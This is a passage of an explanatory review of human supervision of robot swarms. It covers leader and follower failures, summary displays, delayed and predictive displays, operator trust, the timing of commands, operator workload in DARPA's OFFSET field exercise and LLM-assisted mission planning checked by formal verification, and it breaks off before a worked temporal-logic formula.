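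Yadav and colleagues also varied how strongly the members stayed together. People penned fewer members of the looser swarms, which split into smaller groups. A single stray could cause the helper to err, because the software estimated the swarm's centre by averaging the corners of the boundary. For example, if one of six corners is a stray 60 metres from the middle of the main group, and the other five average to that middle, the stray shifts the estimated centre by 60/6 = 10 metres. Averaging the positions of all 25 members would shift it by only 60/25 = 2.4 metres.

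The stray also becomes the farthest corner, 50 metres from the estimated centre, so the helper would stay 53 metres from that centre and might be too far from the main group to push it. Yadav and colleagues corrected the calculation by ignoring groups of fewer than three members. This kept the helper working on the main group, but the software no longer accounted for single strays and pairs.

Real shepherds can tell a dog to "look back" and collect animals left behind, but the participants had no such command. One participant suggested several helpers to round up separate groups. Fourteen of the 24 wanted to combine ready-made moves with direct steering, which would let an operator take over when the swarm splits. Yadav and colleagues did not test the combination.

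### When the leader is lost or faulty

If the only leader stops transmitting, the operator can no longer steer the swarm. Under the follower equation, the remaining robots gather at the average of their own positions if they stay connected. Software that chooses new leaders can restore control.

A swarm may also lose a working leader because the other robots fail to keep up with it. Kolling and colleagues describe a system in which a person steered up to six simulated drones through a device that exchanged forces with one of them. The drones could make and break links in flight, but nothing guaranteed that the network would stay connected.

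A leader that breaks down but keeps transmitting its position can cause more trouble than one that disappears. Under the follower equation, robots respond to a leader with a failed motor exactly as they would to one the operator has parked, so the swarm gathers around it. In Goodrich and colleagues' simulations, tightly aligned groups that would normally travel away stayed closer to their starting point when some members never moved.

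An ordinary robot that gets stuck can have the same effect. Suppose a line of robots has the leader at one end, a stuck robot at the other and four working followers between them. If the leader stops 100 metres from the stuck robot, the followers settle at 20-metre intervals between the two. The stuck robot acts as an unintended second leader, so the group stretches out instead of following the first.

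A leader with a faulty position sensor can take the whole group to the wrong place. The mistake spreads quickly under explicit leadership, while tacit leadership gives the operator more time to notice but does not prevent it. The leader never adjusts to its followers, so under the follower equation they all eventually reach its position, even if only one of them can sense the leader directly. Choosing new leaders may not help if the faulty robot still appears to be working. The software would also need to check that each leader is going where the operator sent it, and alert the operator if it isn't.

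Losing a follower can also reduce the operator's control over the others. Suppose four robots are in a line with the leader second, so that one follower is on one side and two are on the other. Because the two sides are different, the operator can place all three followers independently. If the robot at the end of the longer side fails, the leader is left in the middle of three, and the operator can no longer influence the gap between the two remaining followers.

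Rahimian and Aghdam, in *Structural Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems subject to Simultaneous Failure*, studied whether groups with several leaders remain controllable when robots and links fail at the same time. *Structural Controllability of Multi-Agent Networks* (2016) continued this work and stressed the importance of identifying the links on which control depends. A designer could use such an analysis to decide where to add backup links before a mission. It would not reveal a leader moving normally but in the wrong direction, because every link would still be working.

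## Reading the state of a swarm and timing the next command

An operator must notice that a leader is heading the wrong way before correcting it. The most direct display marks every robot on a map, but it needs a radio link that can carry all the positions and a person who can follow hundreds of moving dots. A display can instead summarise the group by showing, for example, its centre, spread and average direction of travel.

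### Showing the group instead of every robot

In 2012 Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, in *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, tested how much operators lose when they see only a summary. Each of 25 people steered 30 simulated robots by clicking on points for them to head towards. The task was to find six coloured targets and work out which region of the map each was in. Participants used three displays:

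- **Every robot:** The map showed the position and heading of all 30 robots and updated twice a second.
- **Summary:** The map showed the swarm's centre, an ellipse for its spread, its average heading and how much the headings varied. Groups that had split off could send their own summaries.
- **One robot at a time:** Each update came from a single robot, and the last 21 updates stayed on the screen.

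People did well when they saw either a summary of the swarm or every robot, but poorly when they saw one robot at a time. Kolling and colleagues describe the summary in their survey as the swarm's centre and average heading. The additional details probably mattered, because they showed the operator whether the robots agreed on a direction and whether the swarm had broken up.

A summary may also be enough for pushing an object past obstacles. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017), which built on online experiments with human players, reports that this task requires only the average and variance of the robots' positions.

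Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, compared four displays of 256 simulated robots. One showed every robot. Another showed the swarm's centre, an ellipse around the whole swarm and a smaller ellipse around its middle half. The third showed only a few robots spread through the swarm, and the fourth showed only a few around its edge.

In one experiment, 26 people drew the area they expected the swarm to cover at the end of a 30-second trial. Walker scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the swarm's final outline by the total area the two covered, so two shapes of equal size that share two-thirds of their area score 50%. In another, 21 people steered the swarm past obstacles to a goal 80 metres away, sometimes pausing to estimate its position and heading.

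| Display | Average score for predicted area | Time to reach the goal | Estimates of heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every robot | 50.5% | No significant difference from the next two | Most accurate |
| Centre and two ellipses | 51.2% | No significant difference | Less accurate |
| A few robots throughout the swarm | 46.9% | No significant difference | Less accurate |
| Up to eight robots around the edge | 45.5% | Slowest | Least accurate |

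The ellipses worked as well as the full display for everything except heading, which they did not show. They also needed only 34 numbers per update, compared with 768 for the position and heading of all 256 robots.

Participants still preferred to see every robot. In the steering experiment, they also tended to prefer the display of robots around the edge to the display of robots throughout the swarm, although the edge display made them slower. Their ratings were therefore a poor guide to choosing a display.

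### Recognising and predicting what a swarm is doing

People can recognise a swarm's behaviour even when most of its members are not taking part. In an online experiment by Walker, 72 people watched 20-second clips of 2,048 simulated robots that were gathering, spreading out or travelling together. Some of the robots moved at random, and their share rose each time a participant gave the right answer. On average, people could still name the behaviour with 85% moving at random, which left about 300 robots carrying out the behaviour.

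Gathering was the easiest behaviour to recognise. People who watched for longer were better at recognising a travelling swarm, probably because the robots took time to agree on a direction. Several participants said they let their eyes go out of focus and waited for a pattern to appear.

This ability can mislead an operator, because a swarm can move correctly overall even when some robots are not following the order. Participants were also worse at recognising clips in which all the robots moved at random than clips of any real behaviour, so they often saw a pattern where there was none.

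Predicting what a swarm will do is harder. In the first half of each trial in Walker's prediction experiment, people scored 63% for a swarm spreading out, 34% for one gathering and 25% for one travelling together. The scores exaggerate the differences, because a drawing error of a given size lowers the score less when the swarm covers a large area. But a travelling swarm is also hard to predict because a small error in the predicted direction becomes a large error in the predicted final position.

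In an experiment described by Kolling and colleagues, people chose whether a swarm should spread out or gather to cover as much of an area as possible. Their choices improved with practice, from 60% correct to 80% over 50 trials. Guessing would have given about 50%.

Software can also identify some patterns. Kolling and colleagues cite work in which software could distinguish a circling swarm from one travelling in a single direction, using a small sample of the robots' turning rates and neighbour counts. This would be useful because the same setting can produce either pattern.

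### What a summary hides

Suppose 100 robots have a spread of 10 metres, measured as the standard deviation of their positions, and one strays 50 metres from the centre. The centre moves by only 50/100 = 0.5 metres, and the spread rises to

√((99 × 10² + 50²)/100 − 0.5²) ≈ 11.1 metres

The operator would see almost the same figures if all the robots had moved slightly further apart, so the operator cannot tell from either figure that a robot has strayed, or which robot it is.

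The centre and spread can also mislead when a swarm splits. If it divides into two equal groups 60 metres apart, the centre lies 30 metres from both, where there may be no robots. The spread rises to about 32 metres, but a single, widely scattered swarm could produce the same figure. Separate summaries for each group, as in Nunnally and colleagues' display, avoid this problem.

Walker's two ellipses would reveal a stray robot better than an average does, because the outer ellipse stretches to include it while the inner one hardly changes. The operator would know roughly where to look, but not which robot had strayed or why.

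Software could also flag any robot more than three standard deviations from the centre. The stray in the example is (50 − 0.5)/11.1 = 4.5 standard deviations away, so the software would flag it. But if ten robots stray to the same place, they shift the centre 5 metres towards them and raise the standard deviation to almost 18 metres. Each is then only 2.5 standard deviations from the centre, so the software flags none of them. Comparing robots with the median position would work better, because a few strays barely affect it.

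A rule based on position can't detect a robot that flies normally with a broken camera, or a hijacked one that stays in formation while sending its pictures to someone else. The software would need other evidence, such as the robot's sensor readings or the source of its orders. A robot with a faulty position sensor may also report that it is where it should be, so its neighbours would have to check its position.

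An operator may also miss a problem when the display shows every robot. In Hunt and colleagues' experiment, people had trouble identifying one missing drone from a flock of at most 24. *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* cites evidence that people manage a swarm's collective state significantly better than its individual members, and that performance drops when they control more than six or seven objects individually. In Walker's experiments, people answered questions about the whole group, so the success of the ellipses does not show that operators could use them to find one faulty robot.

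A practical display might therefore show the summary by default and add individual robots only when software detects an exception. Sound or vibration could alert the operator. Kolling and colleagues describe a study of 16 people in which operators responded faster to information about a swarm when they received it through more than one sense.

### Showing where the swarm will be

A delayed display shows where the robots used to be. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) tested a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, so operators waited 20 seconds to see the effect of an order. The 21 participants guided 40 simulated robots around an area 100 metres square that contained 40 hidden targets. A target counted only when at least six robots detected it at the same time.

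In one condition, the display added a faint marker where each robot would be 20 seconds later if it kept its heading and its speed of 0.5 metres per second. If a new order was due to arrive sooner, the prediction ran only until then.

| Measure | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Rate of covering the richest areas, in square metres per second | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
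| Average number of heading orders | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets found and the coverage of the richest areas. With predictions, neither measure differed significantly from the condition without a delay. Predictions may not have removed the whole effect, though, since both averages remained lower and a study of this size could easily miss a small difference.

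The predictions were also simple, because they assumed that each robot would travel 10 metres in a straight line, although the robots were still adjusting to their neighbours. If a robot soon turned by 60 degrees, its predicted position could be wrong by as much as 10 metres. The display was therefore least reliable just after an order took effect, when many robots were turning. A better version could simulate the local rules, but it would still not predict events such as a robot getting stuck.

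### Trust in a swarm

More information does not necessarily increase an operator's trust. In another experiment by Walker, 22 people used 32 simulated robots to search for hidden targets. One group saw the robots, the area they had explored and the number of targets found. The second group also saw the communication links between robots and a graph of the swarm's size and recent finds.

The extra information did not significantly increase the number of targets found. People who had it reported a higher workload and, in questionnaires after each trial, less trust in the swarm. Many said it was unnecessary or distracting. Walker recommended drawing such information on the swarm itself, for example as a cone that widens when the robots' headings diverge.

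In some trials, Walker also weakened the rule that kept the robots travelling in the same direction, doing so five times in five minutes. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between trials with and without these failures, but it fell when the robots' headings varied more. Diverging headings are a reasonable warning that a swarm may break up, but an operator who relies on them would not notice a broken camera. Because the failures affected every robot, the experiment did not test how people respond when a single robot fails.

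A swarm's appearance can influence people more than its results do. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, showed 90 people simulated groups of ten robots searching for a target area. Participants judged groups to be more competent when there was more space between the robots, and warmer when robots that knew the target's location spent longer sharing it before heading there.

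Those impressions predicted which groups people preferred much better than the groups' speed at the task did. On a common scale, the effect on preference was 0.92 for competence, 0.74 for warmth and 0.12 for speed. The same people rated competence, warmth and preference one after another, which probably strengthened the link between them. Preferring a group is also not the same as trusting it, but the result is still a reason not to judge a swarm by how well it seems to cooperate.

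People check automation less carefully when it has been reliable. Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* that an operator whose swarm performs well at first will probably miss a later failure. Automatic checks are therefore most useful when the swarm has been performing well and the operator has little reason to expect trouble.

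### Why waiting can help

A swarm with neglect benevolence performs better if the operator waits before giving the next command. Its neglect tolerance can still be limited. Performance may improve for a while after a command as the robots coordinate, then deteriorate if nobody attends to the swarm for too long.

One reason to wait before sending the next command is that the robots need time to agree on a direction. In Nunnally and colleagues' bandwidth study, each robot typically misjudged the direction of a new order by 60 degrees, then averaged its heading with its neighbours' headings. If all 30 robots pool their headings, the error in the swarm's direction falls to about 11 degrees (60/√30). If the swarm breaks into groups of five before the robots agree, each group has an error of about 27 degrees (60/√5), and the groups drift apart. Every new order introduces new errors, so the robots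 have to start averaging again.

Waiting can also help because the old order may already be taking the swarm towards the new goal. Suppose a group of robots is 10 metres east of a bridge and has orders to go to a point 10 metres west of it. Its speed is always 0.1 times its remaining distance in metres, so it slows down as it approaches its destination. The operator now wants it to stop at the bridge.

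If the operator gives the new order immediately, the group sets off at 0.1 × 10 = 1 metre per second and keeps slowing down. It comes within 0.1 metres of the bridge after

10 × ln(10/0.1) ≈ 46 seconds

Under the old order, the group sets off at 0.1 × 20 = 2 metres per second. Its position after t seconds is −10 + 20e^(−0.1t) metres, where positive numbers are east of the bridge. It reaches the bridge after 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9 seconds, and an order given at that moment stops it there.

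| When the operator gives the new order | Where the group is | Total time until it settles within 0.1 metres of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 metres east | 46 seconds |
| After 5 seconds | 2.1 metres east | 36 seconds |
| After 6.9 seconds | At the bridge | 7 seconds |
| After 8 seconds | 1 metre west | 31 seconds |
| After 15 seconds | 5.5 metres west | 55 seconds |

An order given about one second late adds 24 seconds, and waiting 15 seconds is worse than not waiting at all. Timing matters less when the operator needs less precision. If the group only has to be within 1 metre of the bridge, any order given between about 6 and 8 seconds works at once, while an immediate order takes 23 seconds.

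A swarm gains less from waiting when its members are in different places. Suppose a second group is already at the bridge, but the old order is sending it to a point 20 metres east. Waiting brings the first group closer to the bridge and takes the second further away. The best time to order both groups to the bridge is after 2.9 seconds, when each is 5 metres from it. This saves only 4 seconds compared with an immediate order.

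Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that neglect benevolence exists in a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to intervene. In a linear system such as the bridge example, each rate of change depends on the robots' positions in fixed proportions. Thome (2014), in a student project also titled *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated the effect with several small wheeled robots.

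The proof does not cover swarms whose robots respond nonlinearly. In Couzin's three-zone model, for example, a robot suddenly ignores distant neighbours when another comes too close. A designer may have to simulate such a swarm to find out whether waiting helps.

### Whether frequent commands do harm

Kolling and colleagues' survey cites a 2012 study of delay by Walker and colleagues as evidence that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse. The study's results support a narrower conclusion. Without delay, operators gave more orders and their swarms were less well connected, scoring 0.084 on a measure that rises as a network becomes harder to split, compared with 0.111 under delay. But these operators also found the most targets, so the delay that made others wait and kept their swarms together also hurt their search.

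Participants also differed in how often they used a second order, which made robots move apart if they were closer than 1.5 metres and together if more than 3 metres apart. Those who gave it after most changes of direction had swarms that were better connected but followed the intended direction less accurately. Those who seldom gave it let the robots agree on a direction more often, but covered less ground. The two groups did not differ in the number of targets they found, so neither strategy was clearly better.

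Nunnally and colleagues warned participants in the bandwidth study that new orders could break up the swarm, but those who gave more orders had better-connected swarms. These participants tended to click close to the swarm's centre, which made robots on opposite sides move towards each other.

The kind of order probably explains much of the difference. Orders in the delay study sent every robot in the same direction, which could not pull the swarm together, whereas those in the bandwidth study sent the robots to a point, which could gather them if it was nearby. A fixed rule such as "wait 20 seconds between orders" would therefore suit some swarms and harm others.

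### Learning the right moment

In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants watched a swarm move from a random arrangement towards one formation and chose when to order it into another. They aimed to reach the second formation as early as possible, and with practice they learned approximately how long to wait.

According to Walker's account of the experiment, the basic display showed only the robots' positions, while the aided display also showed their speeds and headings. Nagavalli and colleagues found that making such information easy to see could improve performance. This makes sense, because an operator who sees only the robots' positions cannot tell whether they are about to pass through the new formation or are moving away from it.

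If software can calculate the best moment to send a command, the operator may not need to learn it. The operator could state the new goal immediately and let the software hold the order until the swarm is ready. The display would have to show that the order was waiting, or the operator might think it had failed and send another. An emergency stop should bypass the wait, because avoiding a collision matters more than reaching a formation sooner.

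Operators also have to decide how much to intervene. In *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2013) let people combine automatic spreading with waypoints. They found that some human influence helped in areas with many obstacles and narrow passages, but beyond a certain amount, more influence made the search worse.

*Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems* (Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, 2019) showed how strong operator influence can override what a swarm has learned. Its simulated robots chose a site much as honeybees choose a nest, by exploring, returning to a hub and recruiting others to promising places. A scripted operator kept placing beacons on one site, acting on outside information that could be wrong. Weak beacons attracted only robots already exploring nearby, so the swarm could often still choose the best site.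 Strong beacons also sent robots out from the hub, and could make the swarm choose any site, even a poor one.

In another test, traps that destroyed robots surrounded the best site, and the operator did not know about them. The swarm lost at most 21% of its robots with weak beacons and at least 80% with strong ones. The display did not show robots away from the hub, but it counted those leaving and returning in each direction. A person watching those counts might have noticed that few robots were returning from the direction of the best site, but only after some had been destroyed.

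## Operator workload with a hundred robots in the field

In November 2021, two engineering teams took their robots to Fort Campbell, a US Army base, for the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme. Taranta and colleagues built their "swarming ecosystem" for this programme. Steinquest (2021) reports in *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* that DARPA wanted a small infantry unit to be able to send hundreds of robots into a city.

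The defence contractor Raytheon BBN led the other team. Two of its members took turns as operator, or "swarm commander". In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the commanders' workload and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm. The data largely support that conclusion, but they also show that much depended on the robots' ability to recover by themselves and on the people who looked after them.

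### The mission and the interface

The team's fleet had 44 ground robots and 139 drones, none costing more than about $3,900. Their mission was to search a mock town for a valuable target. Printed tags represented clues, explosives and enemy fighters, and the robots read them with their cameras. Some tags could disable a robot that came too close, and it then had to abandon its task until a "medic" revived it.

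The operator stood in a building with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset. It showed the town as a three-dimensional model on a table, which the operator could move, turn and enlarge with hand controllers. Pointing at a robot showed its battery level, equipment, radio connection and current task. Robots working on the same task had the same colour, and the operator could handle them as one group. Sounds alerted the operator to new hazards and disabled robots, and side panels listed the tasks under way and the known threats.

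The operator had no live video. The team had tried it in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the radio network could carry few of them. Robots inside buildings lost contact altogether.

### Tactics and mission plans

The team called its plays tactics. They included watching a building, surrounding a place, following another robot and exploring indoors, as well as simple orders such as "stop" and "return to launch". To watch a building, the software sent four drones to view its sides and a fifth to view its roof, which avoids the blind spots of a single circling drone.

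The operator could choose the robots for a tactic in three ways:

- **By name:** The operator entered the call sign of each robot.
- **By group label:** Every robot with that label accepted the tactic.
- **By leaving the choice to software:** A central program, the dispatcher, picked the nearest free robots with the right equipment.

The operator could also start from the map. Selecting a building, for example, filled in the target of a tactic, and the operator then checked the remaining details. A few orders needed no details.

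The team wrote mission plans beforehand, each combining many tactics, and could test the plans in simulation. Some tactics started with the mission, some started when an earlier one finished, and others waited for the operator's signal, which the display showed as a red button under a cover. Most plans began with surveys of several buildings. Each part of town had its own signal, so drones bound for different parts were less likely to collide.

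### How often the operators were overloaded

During 12 shifts, the operators wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture. Most of the time a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into a workload estimate from 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues counted 60 or more as overload.

Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload, which amounts to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The paper reports 3.19%, which is 377 divided by the 11,804 estimates that were not in overload.

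Overload was much more common on 16 November, when visitors watched the first 35 minutes of a shift and the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. During the demonstration, 70 of 432 estimates (16.2%) were in overload, compared with 4.7% for the rest of the shift. The longest overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and came after most of the visitors had left. The longest of the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day.

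The number of robots explains only part of the difference between shifts. These six were among the 12 that Adams and colleagues measured:

| Start of shift | Operator | Robots available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | A | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | B | 91 real, with 30 simulated added later | 7.7% |
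| 17 November, 12:00 | B | Up to 118 real or 125 simulated at different times | 6.1% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | A | 31 real | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | B | 27 real | 2.3% |

Operator A spent far more time in overload with 26 simulated robots than with about 90 real ones, although the simulation figure is less reliable because the team had no speech recordings that day. Operator B's time in overload rose with the number of robots, but visitors and technical failures also made the two larger shifts harder.

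On 17 November, operator B was overloaded for the longest stretch while the team was restarting its software with only 30 simulated robots. About half an hour later, more than 100 simulated robots had tasks at once, and the operator's workload stayed mostly in the normal range. Simulated robots were easier to command than real ones, though, because they always carried out their orders and never blocked each other.

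The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones and counts every robot that took part, not just those active at the same time. On 16 November, the operator sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 only after the team added simulated robots. Taranta and colleagues report 174 real robots under one user in the same month's exercise, but the workload data come only from Raytheon BBN's team.

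### How reliable the workload figures are

Both operators had helped develop the system and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Soldiers with a few days' training might find the same work much harder. According to Steinquest, the next planned step was to have a soldier instead of an engineer command the swarm.

Adams and colleagues could not measure visual workload because an eye tracker did not fit under the headset. They instead used an average from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft, which could hide overload at the busiest moments, when the operator had the most to look at. The noise meter worked in only five shifts, and even then it produced only about 22% of the readings it should have. They replaced the rest with random values close to the average.

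Other errors probably made the estimates too high. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which the software can wrongly count as physical effort. During the overload, which lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, it estimated the operator's physical workload at 63, although the operator was not moving enough to justify that. The operator rated their overall workload at 39 out of 100 at the time, while the software estimated 61.

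The share of time in overload also depends heavily on the threshold. The average workload estimate during the demonstration was 54.9, so with a threshold of 55 instead of 60, about half of the estimates would have counted as overload. Changes within a shift are therefore more informative than the overall figure of 3.1%, because they show which events made the work harder.

### What made the work harder

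On 16 November, the mission plan launched many drones from a small area. Their position readings could be wrong by up to 5 metres, and they often got in each other's way. A blocked drone had to hover while it looked for a new route, which used up its battery. The operator could "nudge" the drone, which made it climb before trying again, or cancel its task and assign it another.

Operators normally waited for the robots to resolve problems on their own. With visitors watching, operator B intervened early to get the drones moving, and the extra orders raised the workload estimate to the overload level within the first five minutes.

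*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) examined the first hour of this shift. More robots became blocked in the minutes when more tactics were issued (correlation 0.45). Some of those tactics were attempts to clear earlier blockages, so the correlation could partly reflect blockages leading to tactics. But simulations of the same plan without the operator's own orders gave almost the same correlation, which suggests that sending out many robots at once was a large part of the problem.

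A better launch plan could prevent some of this work. In Brown and Adams' simulations of the Fort Campbell site, drones spent less total time blocked when they took off in three waves instead of all at once, though six waves were worse than three. Leaving more space between drones on the ground also reduced the total delay.

The operator also had to keep track of which robots were disabled or low on battery. A drone flew home if it had finished its task, if an enemy tag had disabled it or if its battery was low, so the operator could not tell from its return which had happened. The highest workload estimate of the day, 70, came while the operator was trying to work this out and checking on drones that were still blocked. The overload of 3 minutes 35 seconds came during a similar count of which robots were active, disabled or in need of a battery.

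The operators' clearest complaint was having to choose robots one by one. Operator A felt "red lined" when this went on for long. The dispatcher did not distinguish between real and simulated robots, so when staff were working near the real ones, the operator had to pick out simulated robots by hand. A mistake could have launched a drone next to someone. Selecting by hand also made the effort of giving an order grow in proportion to the number of robots, when it should have stayed the same.

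Some hazards required even closer control because several robots had to be within range of a tag at the same time. The operators had to place waypoints precisely while allowing for errors in the positions of both the robots and the tag. This task is closer to the box-pushing problem, where effort grows even faster.

Failures of the radio network made all of this worse. At one point the robots' positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, and operator A described the team as "flying blind". On 17 November, wind gusts reached 28 miles per hour and older drones began to fall out of the air. Colleagues were asking the operator to order them back, but the operator could not do so until the display was receiving data again.

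In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University interview about the trial, Adams says that workload rose while an operator prepared a play and dropped once the operator issued it. Starting a ready-made mission plan hardly changed the workload. But operators could not easily edit a plan after the mission began, so when they learned something new, they had to respond with their own tactics. The plan therefore saved the least effort when events did not follow it.

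### The people behind the operator

One person commanded the robots, while many other staff watched for safety problems, set up the dispatcher and changed batteries. Someone also had to walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive disabled drones. A colleague sometimes told the operator which tactics to issue.

Changing batteries alone would have overwhelmed one person. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. Keeping 81 of them in the air, at 20 minutes per battery, would take 243 batteries an hour, or about four a minute.

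Software spared the operator from arranging handovers between drones. When a drone's battery ran low, it could request a replacement and, if the task needed constant attention, stay until the replacement arrived. Someone still had to change the battery, so the ratio of robots to operators is a poor guide to the total number of people a swarm needs.

### How exceptions bring back the limit

Even if one order directs the whole group, the time spent on exceptions, such as blocked or disabled robots, grows with the number of robots. If plays take up a share p of the operator's time, and each robot needs help r times an hour for s seconds each time, the largest number of robots one person can handle is

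N = 3,600 × (1 − p)/(r × s)

Suppose plays take 30% of the operator's time and each exception takes 30 seconds. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the trial. The operator then has 42 minutes an hour left for exceptions. If each robot needs help twice an hour, it takes one minute of the operator's time per hour, so one operator can handle 42 robots. If each robot needs help once every two hours, it takes an average of 15 seconds per hour, and one operator can handle 168.

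The last column of the table limits the operator to being busy 70% of the time, because Cummings and Mitchell reported that performance suffers above that level. That leaves 24 minutes an hour for exceptions.

| How often each robot needs help | Robots if the operator is always busy | Robots if the operator is busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice an hour | 42 | 24 |
| Once an hour | 84 | 48 |
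| Once every two hours | 168 | 96 |

Making plays quicker to call helps much less than making robots more reliable. With two exceptions per robot each hour, even plays that took no time to call would raise the maximum only from 42 robots to 60. Halving the exceptions instead would raise it to 84.

The congestion data show how much operator time self-recovery can save. In the first hour on 16 November, Brown and Adams counted 241 blockages that lasted a minute or less, and very few that lasted longer. If each of these short blockages had needed 30 seconds of the operator's attention, they would have taken two hours. But 195 of them ended in less than 30 seconds, and helping with only the other 46 would have taken 23 minutes. A display could therefore wait 30 seconds before reporting a blocked drone, as long as it reported any collision risk immediately.

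Exceptions also tend to come in bursts, which the formula doesn't reflect. That mission began with 31 new blockages. An operator who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 15 minutes to get through them, and by then some of the drones would have run out of battery.

When many exceptions have the same cause, a single order may deal with all of them. For example, if all the drones of an older model shared a group label, the operator could recall them together in a high wind. A group order would not help with unrelated problems, such as one drone with a broken camera and another behind a tree.

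A second operator can share the work. On the last day, operators A and B each took half of the team's area. The software measured only A's workload and recorded no overload. A said the arrangement lowered their workload. B felt busier, partly because they had to tell A about orders that might conflict and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary.

### When the size of the swarm changes

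The number of active robots at Fort Campbell changed quickly. On 16 November dozens of drones took off together, and most were back within 15 minutes. In their experiments with vanishing drones, Hunt and colleagues also tested whether such changes affect mental workload, which people rated from 1 to 7 after each clip.

Compared with when the flock size stayed the same, people generally rated their workload the same or lower after the flock grew by two or four drones, and tended to rate it the same or higher after it shrank by two or four. Hunt and colleagues suggest that people adapt to a gradual increase, and that some of the strain of a larger flock remains after it shrinks. This pattern disappeared from the ratings when the change was eight drones or more, but accuracy fell after a large increase and rose after a large decrease.

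Hunt and colleagues propose adding robots gradually and using large changes to "shock" operators out of the leftover strain. Adding robots gradually seems sensible and would also reduce congestion at launch. The shock proposal has little support. Several participants found sudden increases stressful, and because participants watched seven-second clips instead of running a mission, the study couldn't test whether a large change would make operators lose track of one. The effects were also small.

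The earlier studies that Hunt and colleagues review do not support a single maximum swarm size. In some, performance first improved and then declined as the swarm grew.

### How many drones one person directs in practice

Public reports from 2025 and 2026 describe much smaller groups than the one at Fort Campbell, and many are about demonstrations. *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) describes a video of ten quadcopters sending pictures to people on the ground. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* reported that the French company had begun flight trials of a system that lets one operator direct several drones. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics said it had demonstrated something similar, according to Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*.

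The most detailed account of actual use comes from Ukraine, where soldiers command drones with software from the company Swarmer. An operator marks an area to search and gives permission to attack. One drone finds a route to the target, and two others carrying small bombs decide between themselves which will attack and when. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times in about a year, according to SAN's 2025 report *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Most missions used three drones, some used up to eight, and tests had reached 25.

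Ukraine's Arms Monitor later reported more than 100,000 missions with Swarmer's technology since April 2024. That total shows how widely the software has spread, but not how many drones each operator directed.

One pilot can direct all three drones in a typical mission, but the crew also includes a planner and a navigator, so there is still one person per drone, according to To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. An officer said the same mission would need nine people without the software, so the software cuts the crew by two-thirds. If three people could also run a mission with eight drones, there would be between two and three drones per crew member.

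## Giving team orders in plain language

At Fort Campbell, operators' workload rose while they prepared a play and fell once they had issued it. A large language model could do some of that preparation from a typed or spoken sentence, so the operator wouldn't have to find the play in a menu and fill in its details. But ordinary sentences are often ambiguous, and a misread team order can send every robot to the wrong place.

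### From a sentence to a plan

Designs differ, but a typical system works in five steps:

1. The language model receives the order along with a description of the situation, such as a map and a list of what each robot can do.
2. It turns the order into something other software can use. This may be a call to an existing play, a list of tasks, or a formula for what the robots must and must not do.
3. A checker, which is a conventional program and not a language model, tests whether the plan obeys the formula or whether the robots are able to carry it out.
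4. The operator accepts, changes or rejects the plan.
5. Other software divides the tasks among the robots, which steer themselves and avoid obstacles.

Some systems check whether an order is possible before they plan anything. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns the order into a formula, and a filter calculates whether the vehicle can satisfy each part of it. If a part is impossible, the filter passes it back to the model, which explains the problem and asks the operator to change the order.

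Choi and colleagues also tested three language models on a mission that was impossible. ChatGPT-4o classified it as possible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no clear answer. The filter rejected the mission. This was only one mission, and newer models might do better, but there is little reason to rely on a language model's answer when a program can calculate where a drone can fly.

The filter tests each part of an order separately, so it can miss conflicts between the parts. For example, robots may be able to reach a building and to stay out of a courtyard, but they can't do both if the building's only door opens onto the courtyard. The filter can also reject an order that the robots could have carried out, because it may simplify "stay out of the courtyard until you finish the search, within ten minutes" to "stay out of the courtyard for ten minutes".

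### One order as a formula

Suppose the operator tells a group of robots: "Search the north building, come back, and never cross the courtyard." A language model can express this in linear temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The formula uses three statements, each of which is either true or false at any moment:

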